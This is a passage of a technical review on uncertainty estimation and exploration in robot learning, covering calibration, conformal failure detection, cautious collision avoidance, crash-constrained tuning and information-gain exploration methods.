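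Separate heads can also show which input is unfamiliar. When Keller and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera, the head reading raw wrist images detected it every time. When they gave the policy an instruction for a different task, naming objects absent from the scene, none of the heads that read a single raw input detected the problem, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. The decoder head, which reads the inputs after the policy has combined them, detected the mismatch perfectly.

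Unfamiliar situations did not always lead to failure. Mild image noise raised the wrist-camera scores without any observed loss of success. Among the changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some changes to the scene were only moderately detectable but still reduced success by about 40 points. The heads measure how well the demonstrations cover a situation, so they are a reasonable guide to where data is missing, but a low score is not enough to call the next movement safe.

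### Carrying uncertainty through to the action

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for a single pretrained policy, how much the robot's action might change if its training had gone differently, which distance between embeddings does not show. The paper studies flow-matching policies, which turn random numbers into a sequence of movements through many small adjustments. A network computes the direction and size of each adjustment.

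One method treats the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain, using a Laplace approximation to place a bell-shaped distribution around their trained values. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would make the policy fit its training data worse, and wide where the data barely constrains the weights. Each random draw from it gives a slightly different, plausible policy. Running thousands of these policies would show how much their actions vary. Coherent Moment Propagation approximates that spread in a single calculation, which updates the action's mean, its covariance, and its covariance with the weights as the policy adjusts the action.

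An earlier method, BayesDiff, leaves out the covariance with the weights. Suppose a policy makes T adjustments, each scaled by 1/T, and uncertainty about the weights gives each unscaled adjustment an error with variance 1. The policy uses the same weights throughout, so in this example the same error repeats at every adjustment and the total variance is 1. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total variance would be T × (1/T)² = 1/T, or 0.1 with 10 adjustments and 0.01 with 100. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that BayesDiff's variance shrinks toward zero in this way as the adjustments become finer, so computing the action more precisely makes the policy look more certain.

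On three simulated manipulation tasks, BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of the variance in actions across 6,000 random draws of the weights, while Coherent Moment Propagation came within 0.2% of that variance. This confirms that Coherent Moment Propagation carries uncertainty through the adjustments correctly. It doesn't test the Laplace approximation, because the random draws used the same approximation.

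As the test instructions became vaguer, the policy succeeded less often, but the estimated uncertainty barely changed, apparently because the last layer retained too little information about the instruction. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues then added the policy's image, language and joint-state embeddings as inputs to the uncertainty calculation, without changing the policy's actions. With those inputs, the estimated uncertainty rose as the instructions became vaguer.

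They also used the estimates to detect failures during rollouts of π0.5, a successor to π0, on nine simulated household tasks. The better of their two variants classified 79% of rollouts correctly, the highest accuracy among the methods that need only one trained policy. On another set of tasks, ensembles of two trained policies did better. Choosing demonstrations for SmolVLA with the estimates, rather than at random, raised its success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The stored weight distribution took 75 MB, compared with 1.2 GB for a second policy. However, each estimate took 1.85 seconds with π0.5 and 3.38 seconds with SmolVLA, too slow for an arm that must react several times a second.

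### When the number has the right size

Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they match how often and how far the model is wrong. For a bell-shaped distribution, about 68% of true values should fall within one standard deviation (σ) of the prediction and about 95% within two. The share that actually falls within a given range is called coverage. An estimate can rank situations perfectly by uncertainty and still have poor coverage. If every σ is ten times too small, for example, too few true values fall within the range, but the ranking stays the same.

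Singh found this pattern in the four-legged robot's ensemble dynamics model. Over simulated rollouts of 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of true values fell within one standard deviation. The spread needed to be 31 times larger to reach 68%. The ranking may be enough to choose where to explore, but a spread 31 times too small is dangerous when the robot has to keep a safe distance from the edge of a counter.

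One cause was that, when simulating the future, the code averaged the five predictions after each step and gave every member that average as the starting point for the next. The members' errors therefore could not drift apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. But even over a single step, the spread was 6.6 times too small, so accumulated error was only part of the problem.

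Multiplying σ by a correction factor can help, but the right factor here depended on how far ahead the model was predicting. Singh fitted a separate factor for each prediction distance on nine recorded episodes and tested it on a tenth. In the published model, this restored coverage within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, however, coverage within two standard deviations was still only 84%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. For models that Singh trained, the factors often failed to restore coverage on individual episodes the models had never seen. Singh did not train any policies with these estimates, so their effect on a robot's behavior is unknown.

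### Conformal thresholds

A robot may only need to decide whether its uncertainty is high enough to stop. Conformal prediction can set the threshold without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version. The engineer collects successful rollouts that the policy did not train on, notes the highest uncertainty score in each, and sets the threshold at one of the largest of these scores.

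With 20 successful rollouts, for example, the engineer could use the second-highest score as the alarm threshold. Another successful rollout from the same process is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It raises a false alarm only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance is at most 2/21, or 9.5%. Using the highest score lowers this to 4.8%. Guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires at least 99 successful rollouts.

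This calculation requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new rollouts carries no information. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies conformal thresholds to a two-armed robot, notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the environment or operator undermine the guarantee. Learning and exploration undermine it too, so the engineer needs to set a new threshold with fresh rollouts after each policy update.

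Even under the right conditions, the guarantee is narrow. It limits false alarms during successful rollouts in familiar conditions, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains. It doesn't limit missed failures, so a score made of random numbers could meet a 5% limit on false alarms and miss 95% of failures. The guarantee is also an average over all successful rollouts. If one in 20 of those involves glass, a detector could raise a false alarm on every glass rollout and still meet the 5% limit.

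### Where the estimates go wrong

A robot that underestimates its uncertainty in an unfamiliar situation is less likely to collect data there, and less likely to slow down if it ends up there anyway.

An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can be too low when all its members make the same mistake. Five networks trained only on ceramic mugs might all predict that a paper cup will withstand a firm grip. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) measured this kind of agreement in networks that process connected data, such as readings from linked traffic sensors. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even when conditions changed and their errors grew.

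Good training can itself cause the agreement among ensemble members. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* analyzes networks trained across many tasks to make predictions from a few examples. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that almost all paper cups of a certain brand crush or that almost none do. Half the members of an ideal ensemble would predict a 99% chance of crushing, and the other half 1%. But the training objective rewards a prediction of 50%, so every member converges on it. Their disagreement falls to zero, and the robot's ignorance about the brand looks like random variation between cups.

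Ensemble members that share parts are more likely to agree. In the dynamics model that Singh studied, each member shared 89% of its parameters with the others. Training the members independently about doubled the spread relative to the error at 100 steps, but the spread was still too small. Errors also remain if every member lacks something the task requires, such as information about an object's weight. Members can still disagree, though. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, ensembles of just two VLAs continued to rank tasks well by their chance of success.

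Methods based on embeddings fail when the policy gives a new situation almost the same embedding as an old one, a problem called feature collapse. If a white paper cup and a white ceramic mug have the same embedding, the kernel variance is low for both. When Keller and colleagues shifted the robot's reported gripper position by 3 cm, the backbone head detected the shift no better than chance, while a head using only the robot's state detected it every time. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a remedy that constrains each layer during training to keep distant inputs far apart in the embedding. This requires retraining the policy, which the kernel-variance heads are meant to avoid.

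Other estimates mix noise with ignorance. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure how much the path from random numbers to action bends in a flow-matching policy. If only one action fits the situation, an ideal policy follows a straight line at constant speed. The path bends in unfamiliar situations, but also during ordinary grasps, when closing the gripper now or slightly later would both be reasonable. This bending score worked well as a failure alarm and took almost no extra computation. It caught 69% of failures on average across eight simulated settings and a real two-armed robot, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. But a robot that used the score to choose where to explore could keep returning to ordinary grasps.

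The same score can be low even when the policy is wrong. In one simulated kitchen, the policy misread its instruction and turned on the wrong stove burner instead of turning off the correct one. The path barely bent, so the score was low. Rao and colleagues concluded that drawing more actions from the policy would probably not have corrected the mistake.

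## Can a robot learn from crashes without being wrecked?

A robot needs examples of collisions to learn which actions cause them, but a fast collision could destroy it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should crash at low speed. They describe a drone learning to fly in a building full of obstacles. The drone will probably crash in a scene unlike its training data. If it can tell that its model is uncertain there, it can slow down, so that a collision does no damage and the unfamiliar scene is still added to its training data.

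### Slowing down when the model is unsure

A small neural network receives a grayscale camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and estimates the probability of a collision within the next second or two. A planner uses these estimates to compare a fixed list of sequences, which for the drone are 190 straight flights at various angles and speeds. The robot carries out the first movement of the sequence the planner ranks best, takes a new image, and repeats the comparison.

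The network's raw output is a score f, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), turns it into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of −2 becomes 12%. By combining bootstrapping and dropout, the robot gets many slightly different scores for the same image and plan. It then calculates a cautious collision probability:

P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f).

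The engineer chooses λ. At zero, the planner ignores uncertainty, while a larger value makes an uncertain plan look more like a collision.

Kahn and colleagues add the standard deviation to the networks' scores before applying the sigmoid because the sigmoid is almost flat near 0% and 100%, where very different scores give similar probabilities. Suppose two networks score a plan at −8 and −4. Their collision probabilities are 0.03% and 1.8%, whereas scores of −2 and 2, which are equally far apart, give 12% and 88%. With λ = 2, adding the deviation to the scores of −8 and −4 gives a cautious probability of 12%, while adding it to the probabilities would give only 2.7%. A robot that used the second method could fly fast into an unfamiliar scene because its networks all gave low probabilities, even though their scores differed widely.

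The planner then adds the expected cost of a collision to the cost of doing the task badly:

total cost = task cost + P × w × speed²,

where w is the collision weight. A moving robot's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at half the speed releases a quarter of the energy. A high P therefore doesn't forbid movement, but it makes fast movement expensive.

Every run goes into the training data, including those that end in a crash. The networks then train again on all the data so far. As their predictions for a kind of scene converge, the standard deviation falls and the planner chooses higher speeds there. The engineer doesn't have to design a separate safety controller.

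### A worked example

Consider an imaginary drone with a target speed of 1.6 m/s and a collision weight of 4. For simplicity, let the task cost be the squared difference from the target speed, and assume that P stays the same at every speed. (The real network takes the planned speed into account.) At speed v, the total cost is

(v − 1.6)² + 4Pv²,

which is lowest at v = 1.6/(1 + 4P). The mean score is −2 in all three cases below.

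| Case | Standard deviation | λ | Collision probability P | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty term | Ignored | 0 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| Unfamiliar scene | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Same scene after more data | 0.25 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

In the unfamiliar scene, the uncertainty term halves the drone's speed, so a crash would release about a quarter of the energy. Once the networks' predictions agree, the drone flies almost as fast as it would without the term. Its speed remains well below 1.6 m/s because the mean score implies a 12% chance of collision. If further data showed that the route was clear and lowered the mean score to −6, the best speed would rise to 1.58 m/s.

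### Does the uncertainty carry information?

Kahn and colleagues simulated a drone flying past a cylinder at a target speed of 0.5 m/s, guided by 16-by-16-pixel images. Each training run had 20 iterations of 20 rollouts, and they repeated every setting with five random seeds. Without the uncertainty term, the drone came close to the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. Raising λ made crashes rarer and slower but also slowed learning. At large values of λ, the drone never reached the best performance.

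Any penalty that slows a drone down will make its crashes gentler, even if the penalty doesn't depend on uncertainty. To test whether the uncertainty term was doing more than this, Kahn and colleagues replaced it with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and worsened task performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but performance fell sharply. The uncertainty term gave a better trade-off between safety and performance, and they concluded that it was responding to the drone's surroundings.

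This comparison is the study's best evidence that the estimates are useful, but it does not rule out a simpler explanation. The networks' disagreement tends to shrink as data builds up, so the drone would start slowly and speed up even if its estimates did not differ between scenes. Comparing the drone's results with those from a penalty that shrank on a fixed schedule would have tested this.

Raising the collision weight instead of adding the uncertainty term did not reduce collisions in simulation. The worked example suggests why. If the networks give an unfamiliar obstacle a mean score of −6, the predicted collision probability is 0.25%. Raising the weight from 4 to 40 then lowers the best speed only from 1.58 to 1.46 m/s, because the weight multiplies a probability that is wrongly close to zero. If the networks' scores also have a standard deviation of 6, the uncertainty term with λ =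 1 raises the probability to 50%, and the best speed drops to 0.53 m/s even with the original weight.

### The real drone and the toy car

The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around a single obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 m/s. Kahn and colleagues started each experiment with the same six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The drone then went through five rounds of flying and retraining. They ran five experiments with λ = 2 and five without the uncertainty term. With the term, the drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach the target speed and performed the task worse by the end.

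Few of these collisions had to be physical crashes, because a pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent and the algorithm recorded each takeover as a collision. The experiment therefore shows that the uncertainty term reduced dangerous approaches to the obstacle, but not that the drone could have survived the remaining ones without a pilot.

The one-tenth-scale car tests the idea of learning from crashes more directly. It learned without human demonstrations and could hit obstacles at full speed, and switches on its front registered each impact. Its target speed was 1.2 m/s. Kahn and colleagues ran two experiments with the uncertainty term and two without, each with about 15 minutes of driving. With the term, the car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 m/s and reached similar speeds by the end of training. Under both methods, nearly 70% of the final rollouts were free of collisions.

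### How much do so few runs show?

The 13% difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the uncertainty term had no effect, both experiments with it would have fewer fast crashes than both experiments without it one time in six. There were more crashes than experiments, but crashes within an experiment are not independent, because they all shape the same networks. The drone's five experiments of each kind could provide much better evidence. If the term had no effect, all five with it would do better than all five without it only once in 252 times. However, Kahn and colleagues reported combined results, which do not show whether every experiment with the term did better than every one without it.

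*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) recommends comparing methods over many random seeds and, where possible, several tasks. It also recommends reporting medians, since a few very bad runs can distort an average, and its own example uses 20 seeds per method. The paper covers a different family of learning methods, but the statistical problem is the same.

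The physical tests were also limited, since each robot learned and performed in one simple setting. The study measured crashes and task performance, but it did not test the claim that the training data would become more diverse, or whether the robots would do better in a new building. The results support the claim that slowing down under uncertainty makes training safer, most clearly in simulation.

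### Too much caution, or too little

The method avoids uncertainty. Suppose a drone can reach its goal through a familiar corridor or an unfamiliar one. The uncertainty term makes the unfamiliar corridor look more dangerous, so the drone takes the familiar one every time. It collects no data in the other corridor, its uncertainty there stays high, and it may never find out that the other route is better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the real drone may have ended up performing worse because it got stuck this way. They propose combining their method with exploration that is optimistic but cautious.

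Another possible explanation is that the drone's uncertainty estimates were too high, which would make it fly too slowly even where it had enough data. Estimates that are too low are more dangerous, because the drone might not slow down. The physical robots had to plan in real time, so each used only five bootstrapped networks, compared with 50 in simulation. This probably made the uncertainty estimates cruder in the experiments where a crash could do real damage.

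In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) found both kinds of problem in simulation. When an obstacle stood close to the starting point, a robot with a constant penalty on uncertainty never learned to get around it, and 80% of its runs ended in a collision. Rewarding uncertainty early in training and penalizing it later solved this, though the robot took risks early on, when crashes were simulated and did no damage. In another test, a robot trained among agents that helped to avoid collisions met agents that did not. Its uncertainty barely rose, so nothing prompted it to take extra care.

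Lütjens and colleagues also removed the link between uncertainty and speed, because slowing down is not always safe. A car that brakes suddenly on a highway may cause a crash. Their robot steers away from uncertain obstacles instead.

### Making each crash cheaper

If crashes do little damage, a robot can learn from them without estimating its uncertainty. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, fitted a hobby drone with a protective hull that was cheap to replace and crashed it 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flying. The drone picked a random direction, flew straight until it hit something, returned to its starting point and tried again. A network learned to distinguish images taken at the start of each flight, when the way ahead was clear, from those taken just before impact.

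In six test environments, the resulting policy flew farther before colliding than a policy that estimated distances from the camera image. It also flew farther than human pilots in two of them, including a narrow hallway, where it averaged 115 m and they averaged 96 m. In the other four, the pilots flew roughly two to three times as far as the policy. Each average came from only five flights. The hull protected the drone's rotors, but a hull would not make a larger or faster robot safe for the people and objects around it.

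Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues also moved toward training in which crashes do little harm. In *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (2017), they trained another toy car to predict collisions, this time without an uncertainty term. The car drove at a constant 1.2 m/s, the target speed in the earlier study, and backed up by itself after each crash. After four hours of training, it traveled an average of 52 m between crashes, compared with 3.4 m for a car that moved at random. A person had to help only when the car flipped over, about once every 30 minutes. Automatic recovery from crashes was apparently enough for such a small, sturdy car.

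A robot can also learn from near misses. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a 17 kg outdoor robot on 42 hours of driving data that the robot collected itself. In urban areas, the robot recorded a collision whenever its laser scanner detected an obstacle close by, to avoid damaging property. Off-road, the scanner registered tall grass as an obstacle, which would have taught the robot to avoid grass it could drive through. There, the robot relied instead on motion sensors that detected actual collisions.

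In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a human monitor took over from a sidewalk robot when necessary, as the pilot had in the earlier drone experiment. The robot learned to predict which actions would make the monitor switch off its autonomy, and then to avoid them. This approach did better than the imitation and reinforcement learning methods the paper compared it with. It can teach a robot about hazards that have not yet caused a collision, as long as the monitor notices them in time.

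### When a crash leaves no other data

In the collision studies, a crash still provides useful data because the robot has camera images from the moments before impact. But sometimes a robot learns only that it crashed. This often happens when engineers tune a controller with Bayesian optimization, which fits a Gaussian process to the results of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next setting. For example, an engineer might tune how stiffly a robot's legs respond to make it jump higher. If the motors shut down in midair, the attempt provides no valid jump height.

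A common solution is to give every crash a fixed, bad score, but choosing that score takes expertise. Too harsh a penalty can lower the Gaussian process's predictions for good settings near the crash, while the robot may keep returning to settings that fail if the penalty is too mild.

*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) uses one Gaussian process to predict performance. It learns only from successful attempts, so crashes don't need an invented score. A second Gaussian process predicts the quantity that causes the crash, such as motor current. After a successful jump, this second model receives the measured current and learns that it was below some limit c. After a crash, it learns only that the current was above c. The method estimates c from the successes and failures, so nobody has to know it in advance.

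If the model predicts a current with mean μ and standard deviation σ for a new setting, then

P(success) = Φ((c − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, with a limit of 112 amperes, a predicted mean of 104 and a standard deviation of 8, the chance of success is Φ(1), or 84%. The method multiplies this chance by the improvement it expects. A setting with an expected improvement of 5 cm and an 84% chance of success scores 4.2. It beats one with an expected improvement of 8 cm and a 40% chance, which scores 3.2. Risky settings score lower, but the method doesn't forbid them.

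Marco and colleagues used this method to tune four settings on Solo, a lightweight four-legged robot. If its motors drew too much current, the voltage dropped and they all shut down, so the robot landed badly. Of 50 jumps, 10 failed, all with settings that made the legs respond very strongly. The best combination, tried on the 26th jump, raised the robot's body to 0.78 m, and ten repeat jumps confirmed the result. The previous best, after extensive manual tuning, was 0.65 m. Since the body starts at 0.25 m, it rose about a third farther than before.

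The best setting was close to the ones that failed. The best jump used about 104 amperes across the eight motors combined, and the method estimated the limit at 112. If an engineer had guessed the limit too low, the search might never have reached that setting. The estimate should be treated with some caution because the method assumes that the limit is slightly above the highest current in any successful jump. The result also comes from a single search on one robot.

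Marco and colleagues ran 100 repetitions on each of three mathematical test problems, with 2, 6 and 10 settings. Their method avoided failure in 79%, 69% and 78% of trials, compared with about 70%, 64% and 52% for methods that used penalties. It also found better settings. Two other methods were more cautious and failed less often. One searched only near its starting point and found worse settings on two of the problems. The other, SafeOpt, had no failures on the problem with two settings but never left the safe region where it began.

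A stumble and a fall that breaks a leg get the same crash label. Marco and colleagues therefore limit their method to failures that are unwanted but not catastrophic. Few researchers have used methods of this kind on physical robots. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly modeled crashes that leave no result, while 16 tried to keep every trial safe. Stenger and colleagues also describe a compromise for robots that can survive only a few crashes, in which the engineer limits how many failures can occur during the search.

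## How does a robot seek out what it does not know?

A drone that slows down in unfamiliar scenes still has no reason to enter them. To widen its data on purpose, a robot needs an incentive to go where its model is uncertain. Most methods provide an intrinsic reward for gaining information, which either replaces the task reward or adds to it. These methods usually include no safety constraint, and researchers have tested them mostly in simulation.

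### Measuring information

Information gain is the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about something unknown. For a robot, the unknown is usually f, the true dynamics of its body and surroundings. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, define the gain from an observation y as

I(f; y) = H(y) − H(y | f),

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread. H(y) includes everything that makes the outcome hard to predict. H(y | f) is the part that would remain if the robot knew the dynamics perfectly, which is pure noise. The difference is what the robot can learn.

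For a Gaussian process, this formula becomes very simple. The entropy of a bell-shaped distribution depends only on its variance v, and equals ½ log(2πe v). Before a trial at input x, the outcome has variance σ²(x) + λ, the model's own variance plus the measurement noise. If the robot knew f, only λ would remain. Subtracting one entropy from the other gives

information gain = ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/λ).

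If the noise is the same everywhere, the gain rises with σ²(x), so the most informative next trial is the one with the highest posterior variance. If the arm has released a cup once, at one grip force, and the noise variance is 0.01, repeating that trial would yield 0.5 bits. A trial at distance 1 from that force would yield 3.0 bits, and one at distance 3 would yield 3.3.

Adding up these gains over a rollout can count the same information twice. The gains from two trials at distance 3 add up to 6.7 bits, but the two trials together yield only 3.8, because the first reveals most of what the second would. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the sum is never less than the true gain, so if the sum falls to zero, the robot has nothing left to learn along that rollout.

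### Why the robot has to plan ahead

A robot can reach the state with the highest variance only by running a policy, and it collects data from whatever states it passes through. Suppose the only paper cup in the kitchen is in a closed cupboard. Opening the cupboard takes five familiar movements that yield 0.1 bits each, and squeezing the cup then yields 3.3 bits, for a total of 3.8. Squeezing a mug on the counter yields 0.5 bits immediately, but at most 3.0 over the same six steps. An arm that looks one step ahead will choose the mug, while one that looks six steps ahead will open the cupboard.

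Reacting to surprise has another drawback. A robot can calculate how surprising an outcome was only after it happens, so the reward leads it back to places that surprised it before, even though it may have already trained on that data. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulated agent called Plan2Explore with a version that could plan only one step beyond the states in its data. Plan2Explore, which planned further ahead, performed better.

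### Prediction error and the noise trap

The oldest intrinsic reward of this kind is the model's prediction error, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. The robot predicts the next state, observes what happens, and receives a reward equal to the difference. The model's errors are often large where it lacks data, so the reward attracts the robot to unfamiliar situations. But they are also large wherever the outcome is random.

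Suppose the wet cup is equally likely to slide 1 cm left or right at each release. The best possible prediction is 0, which is wrong by 1 cm every time, so the average squared error never falls below 1 cm². A reward based on disagreement, by contrast, shrinks as the number of trials grows, because each model in a bootstrapped ensemble predicts roughly the average slide in its own resample, and these averages converge.

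| Trials with the wet cup | Average squared prediction error | Variance between the models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1.1 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | about 1.01 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000 | about 1.001 | about 0.001 |

An arm with the prediction-error reward receives about 1 each time it releases the wet cup, however long it continues. As it learns to predict everything else in the kitchen, its other rewards shrink, and the cup becomes the most rewarding option left. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing random static. With the disagreement reward, the arm stops returning to the cup after enough trials.

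*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured the trap in a simulated world where some cells produced random observations. With raw prediction error as the reward, the model's error stayed between 5.5 and 5.9 from step 14,000 onward. Rewarding the improvement in prediction after each training update, which Schmidhuber also proposed, brought the error down to about 2.9, but this was still worse on average than exploring at random. A single noisy sample can make the model appear to have improved when it has not. The paper's method, which uses a trained critic, got the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner than the improvement reward did.

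*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also rewards learning progress, because random outcomes offer none in the long run. It calls robust exploration despite such noise an open problem.

Disagreement worked better in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven exploration methods in simulation. In three tasks set in grids of rooms, the agent could issue a command whose only effect was to change the colors of the floor or an object at random. Five of the methods almost stopped solving the tasks, including one that multiplied ensemble disagreement by a measure of novelty within the episode. Only Plan2Explore and the paper's own method, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), still solved a substantial number.

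Joseph and colleagues argue that ensemble disagreement makes an agent immune to such distractions, but their results do not fully support this. Plan2Explore covered less of a maze when its simulated four-legged robot could change the colors of the walls. The models agree only once they have enough data, and the robot may spend a lot of time at the noise source before then.

Information gain reduces this problem by comparing disagreement with noise. If the ensemble's predictions for a wet cup disagree with a variance of 0.1 and the noise variance is 1, another trial is expected to provide 0.07 bits of information. With the same disagreement about a dry cup and a noise variance of 0.01, a trial is expected to provide 1.7 bits. A reward based on disagreement alone would be the same for both cups. However, the robot needs a good estimate of the noise for each cup to benefit from using information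 gain.

### How Plan2Explore uses disagreement

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) introduced the variance between an ensemble's predictions as an intrinsic reward for exploration. Plan2Explore added planning. It compresses camera images into short lists of numbers and trains a dynamics model to predict how those numbers will change. Five smaller networks also predict the next image's numbers, and the variance between their predictions is the reward.

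The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. It trains the dynamics model and the five networks on all the data so far.
2. It trains an exploration policy on rollouts simulated by the dynamics model, rewarding disagreement at every step.
3. It runs that policy in the environment and adds the results to its data.

Because the second step happens inside the model, the agent can try thousands of plans without moving. After exploration, the engineer provides a reward for a task, and the agent trains a new policy for it in the same dynamics model. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore almost matched Dreamer, an agent that had received the task reward from the start.

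Plan2Explore scores each step of a plan separately, so it can give the full reward several times for the same gap in the data. CIG corrects this by subtracting the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already explain. In a task with seven connected rooms, CIG reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore by the end of training. The correction matters less when there is little to discover. On a simple tabletop scene with buttons, a drawer, a window and a block, Plan2Explore covered everything sooner than CIG.

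These rewards are harder to use on a physical robot that learns from video. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates from a constantly updated video model can be unstable as a live reward, and collects data from varied autonomous play instead.

### OPAX and optimistic exploration

Sukhija and colleagues' method, OPAX (Optimistic Active Exploration), ignores tasks entirely and tries to learn the dynamics everywhere the robot can go. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

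Σₜ Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ²(xₜ, uₜ)/λ),

where xₜ is the state at step t, uₜ is the action, and j runs over the components of the state, such as joint angles and speeds. This is the information-gain formula summed over a whole rollout, without the constant ½, which does not affect the choice of policy.

To evaluate a policy, OPAX has to predict where it would lead, but the true dynamics are unknown. The simplest solution is to trust the model's average prediction. OPAX instead plans with optimism, as if the unknown will turn out in the way that yields the most information. It simulates each step as

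xₜ₊₁ = μ(xₜ, uₜ) + βσ(xₜ, uₜ)ηₜ + noise,

where μ is the average prediction and βσ is half the width of the confidence band. The planner chooses ηₜ, between −1 and 1 for each component, together with the action. For example, the model might predict that a push will slide a cup 10 cm, give or take 5 cm, while the nearest unfamiliar surface starts 13 cm away. A planner using the average would conclude that the push falls short. OPAX can set ηₜ to 0.6 and plan as if the cup will reach the new surface. If it doesn't, the attempt still provides data that narrows the band.

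Optimism allowed Sukhija and colleagues to prove that this exploration eventually succeeds. They assume that a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel can represent the dynamics, and that the noise is bell-shaped. With high probability, the largest variance that any policy can expect to meet after N episodes of T steps is then at most proportional to

β T^(3/2) √(γ/N).

Here γ is the most information that N episodes could provide. For common smooth kernels, γ and β grow slowly enough that the bound shrinks to zero. Ignoring this growth, quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound, and doubling their length multiplies it by 2.8. As the bound shrinks, the model's uncertainty approaches zero for every state and action that the robot can reach within an episode. That includes states in which the robot would damage itself, since OPAX cannot exclude them. There is no equally strong proof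 for neural networks, whose worst-case complexity is much harder to bound.

On a simulated pendulum, Sukhija and colleagues sampled reachable states and actions at random and measured how uncertain the model was about them. OPAX reduced the highest uncertainty faster than random actions did. But its optimism, which was essential to the proof, made little difference here. Planners that were not optimistic did just as well with a Gaussian process and only slightly worse with ensembles.

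The experiments also tested whether the models were useful for tasks. H-UCRL, an agent that explores optimistically to learn a single task, performed about as well as OPAX on the tasks H-UCRL trained for. On new tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run backward, OPAX did much better. The largest test used a simulated arm and four blocks, a system whose state has 58 dimensions. After exploring, OPAX used its model to pick and place, throw and flip the blocks, and succeeded at least as often as the best alternative. The arm results come from only three random seeds, and none of the experiments used a physical robot.

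### Information that no task needs

Pure exploration does not favor information that is useful for a task. An arm that only needs to load a dishwasher could spend hours learning how a dish towel crumples or how spoons bounce on the floor. Avoiding the noise trap doesn't prevent this, because these facts are learnable. The more states the robot can reach, the more time it can spend on ones that no task will require.

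*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related problem on real robots. A robot's movements reveal some of its physical parameters, such as masses, friction and motor strength, much better than others. The paper measures this with Fisher information, which is high when a small change in a parameter would noticeably change the robot's likely movements. Maximizing the total over all parameters can be misleading because two parameters may have almost the same effect and so be hard to tell apart.

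For example, a box can resist a push because it is heavy or because the floor is rough. Suppose pushing it gives a Fisher information of 10 about mass and 10 about friction, with an overlap of 9. Lifting the box gives 6 about mass and nothing about friction. By total information, pushing wins by 20 to 6. If the robot doesn't know the friction, however, the information that pushing provides about mass alone is

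10 − 9²/10 = 1.9.

Lifting is therefore three times as informative about mass. QOED, Yu and colleagues' method, selects the parameters that the data can distinguish and subtracts their overlap with the other parameters in this way.

In a test of QOED, a Franka arm had to estimate the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, then balance them in a stack. The arm succeeded in 89% of trials with QOED, compared with 8% when it sought information about all parameters. Selecting parameters without subtracting the overlap raised success only to 17%. The paper describes 18 trials per method, but 8% is not a whole number of successes out of 18, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the gap is still large.

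Another experiment used a wheeled vehicle with a broken axle and with a heavy cart in tow. Under the full-information objective, the vehicle spent 89.5% of its exploration time on mass and friction, and the estimates often failed to settle. Under QOED, it spent 52.5% of its time on them, leaving more for the wheel fault and the pull of the cart. But QOED chooses parameters by how well the data can reveal them, not by how much a task depends on them. A task reward can add a preference for the parameters that matter to the task.

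### Adding an information bonus to the task reward

*SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adds the model's epistemic uncertainty to the task reward at each step:

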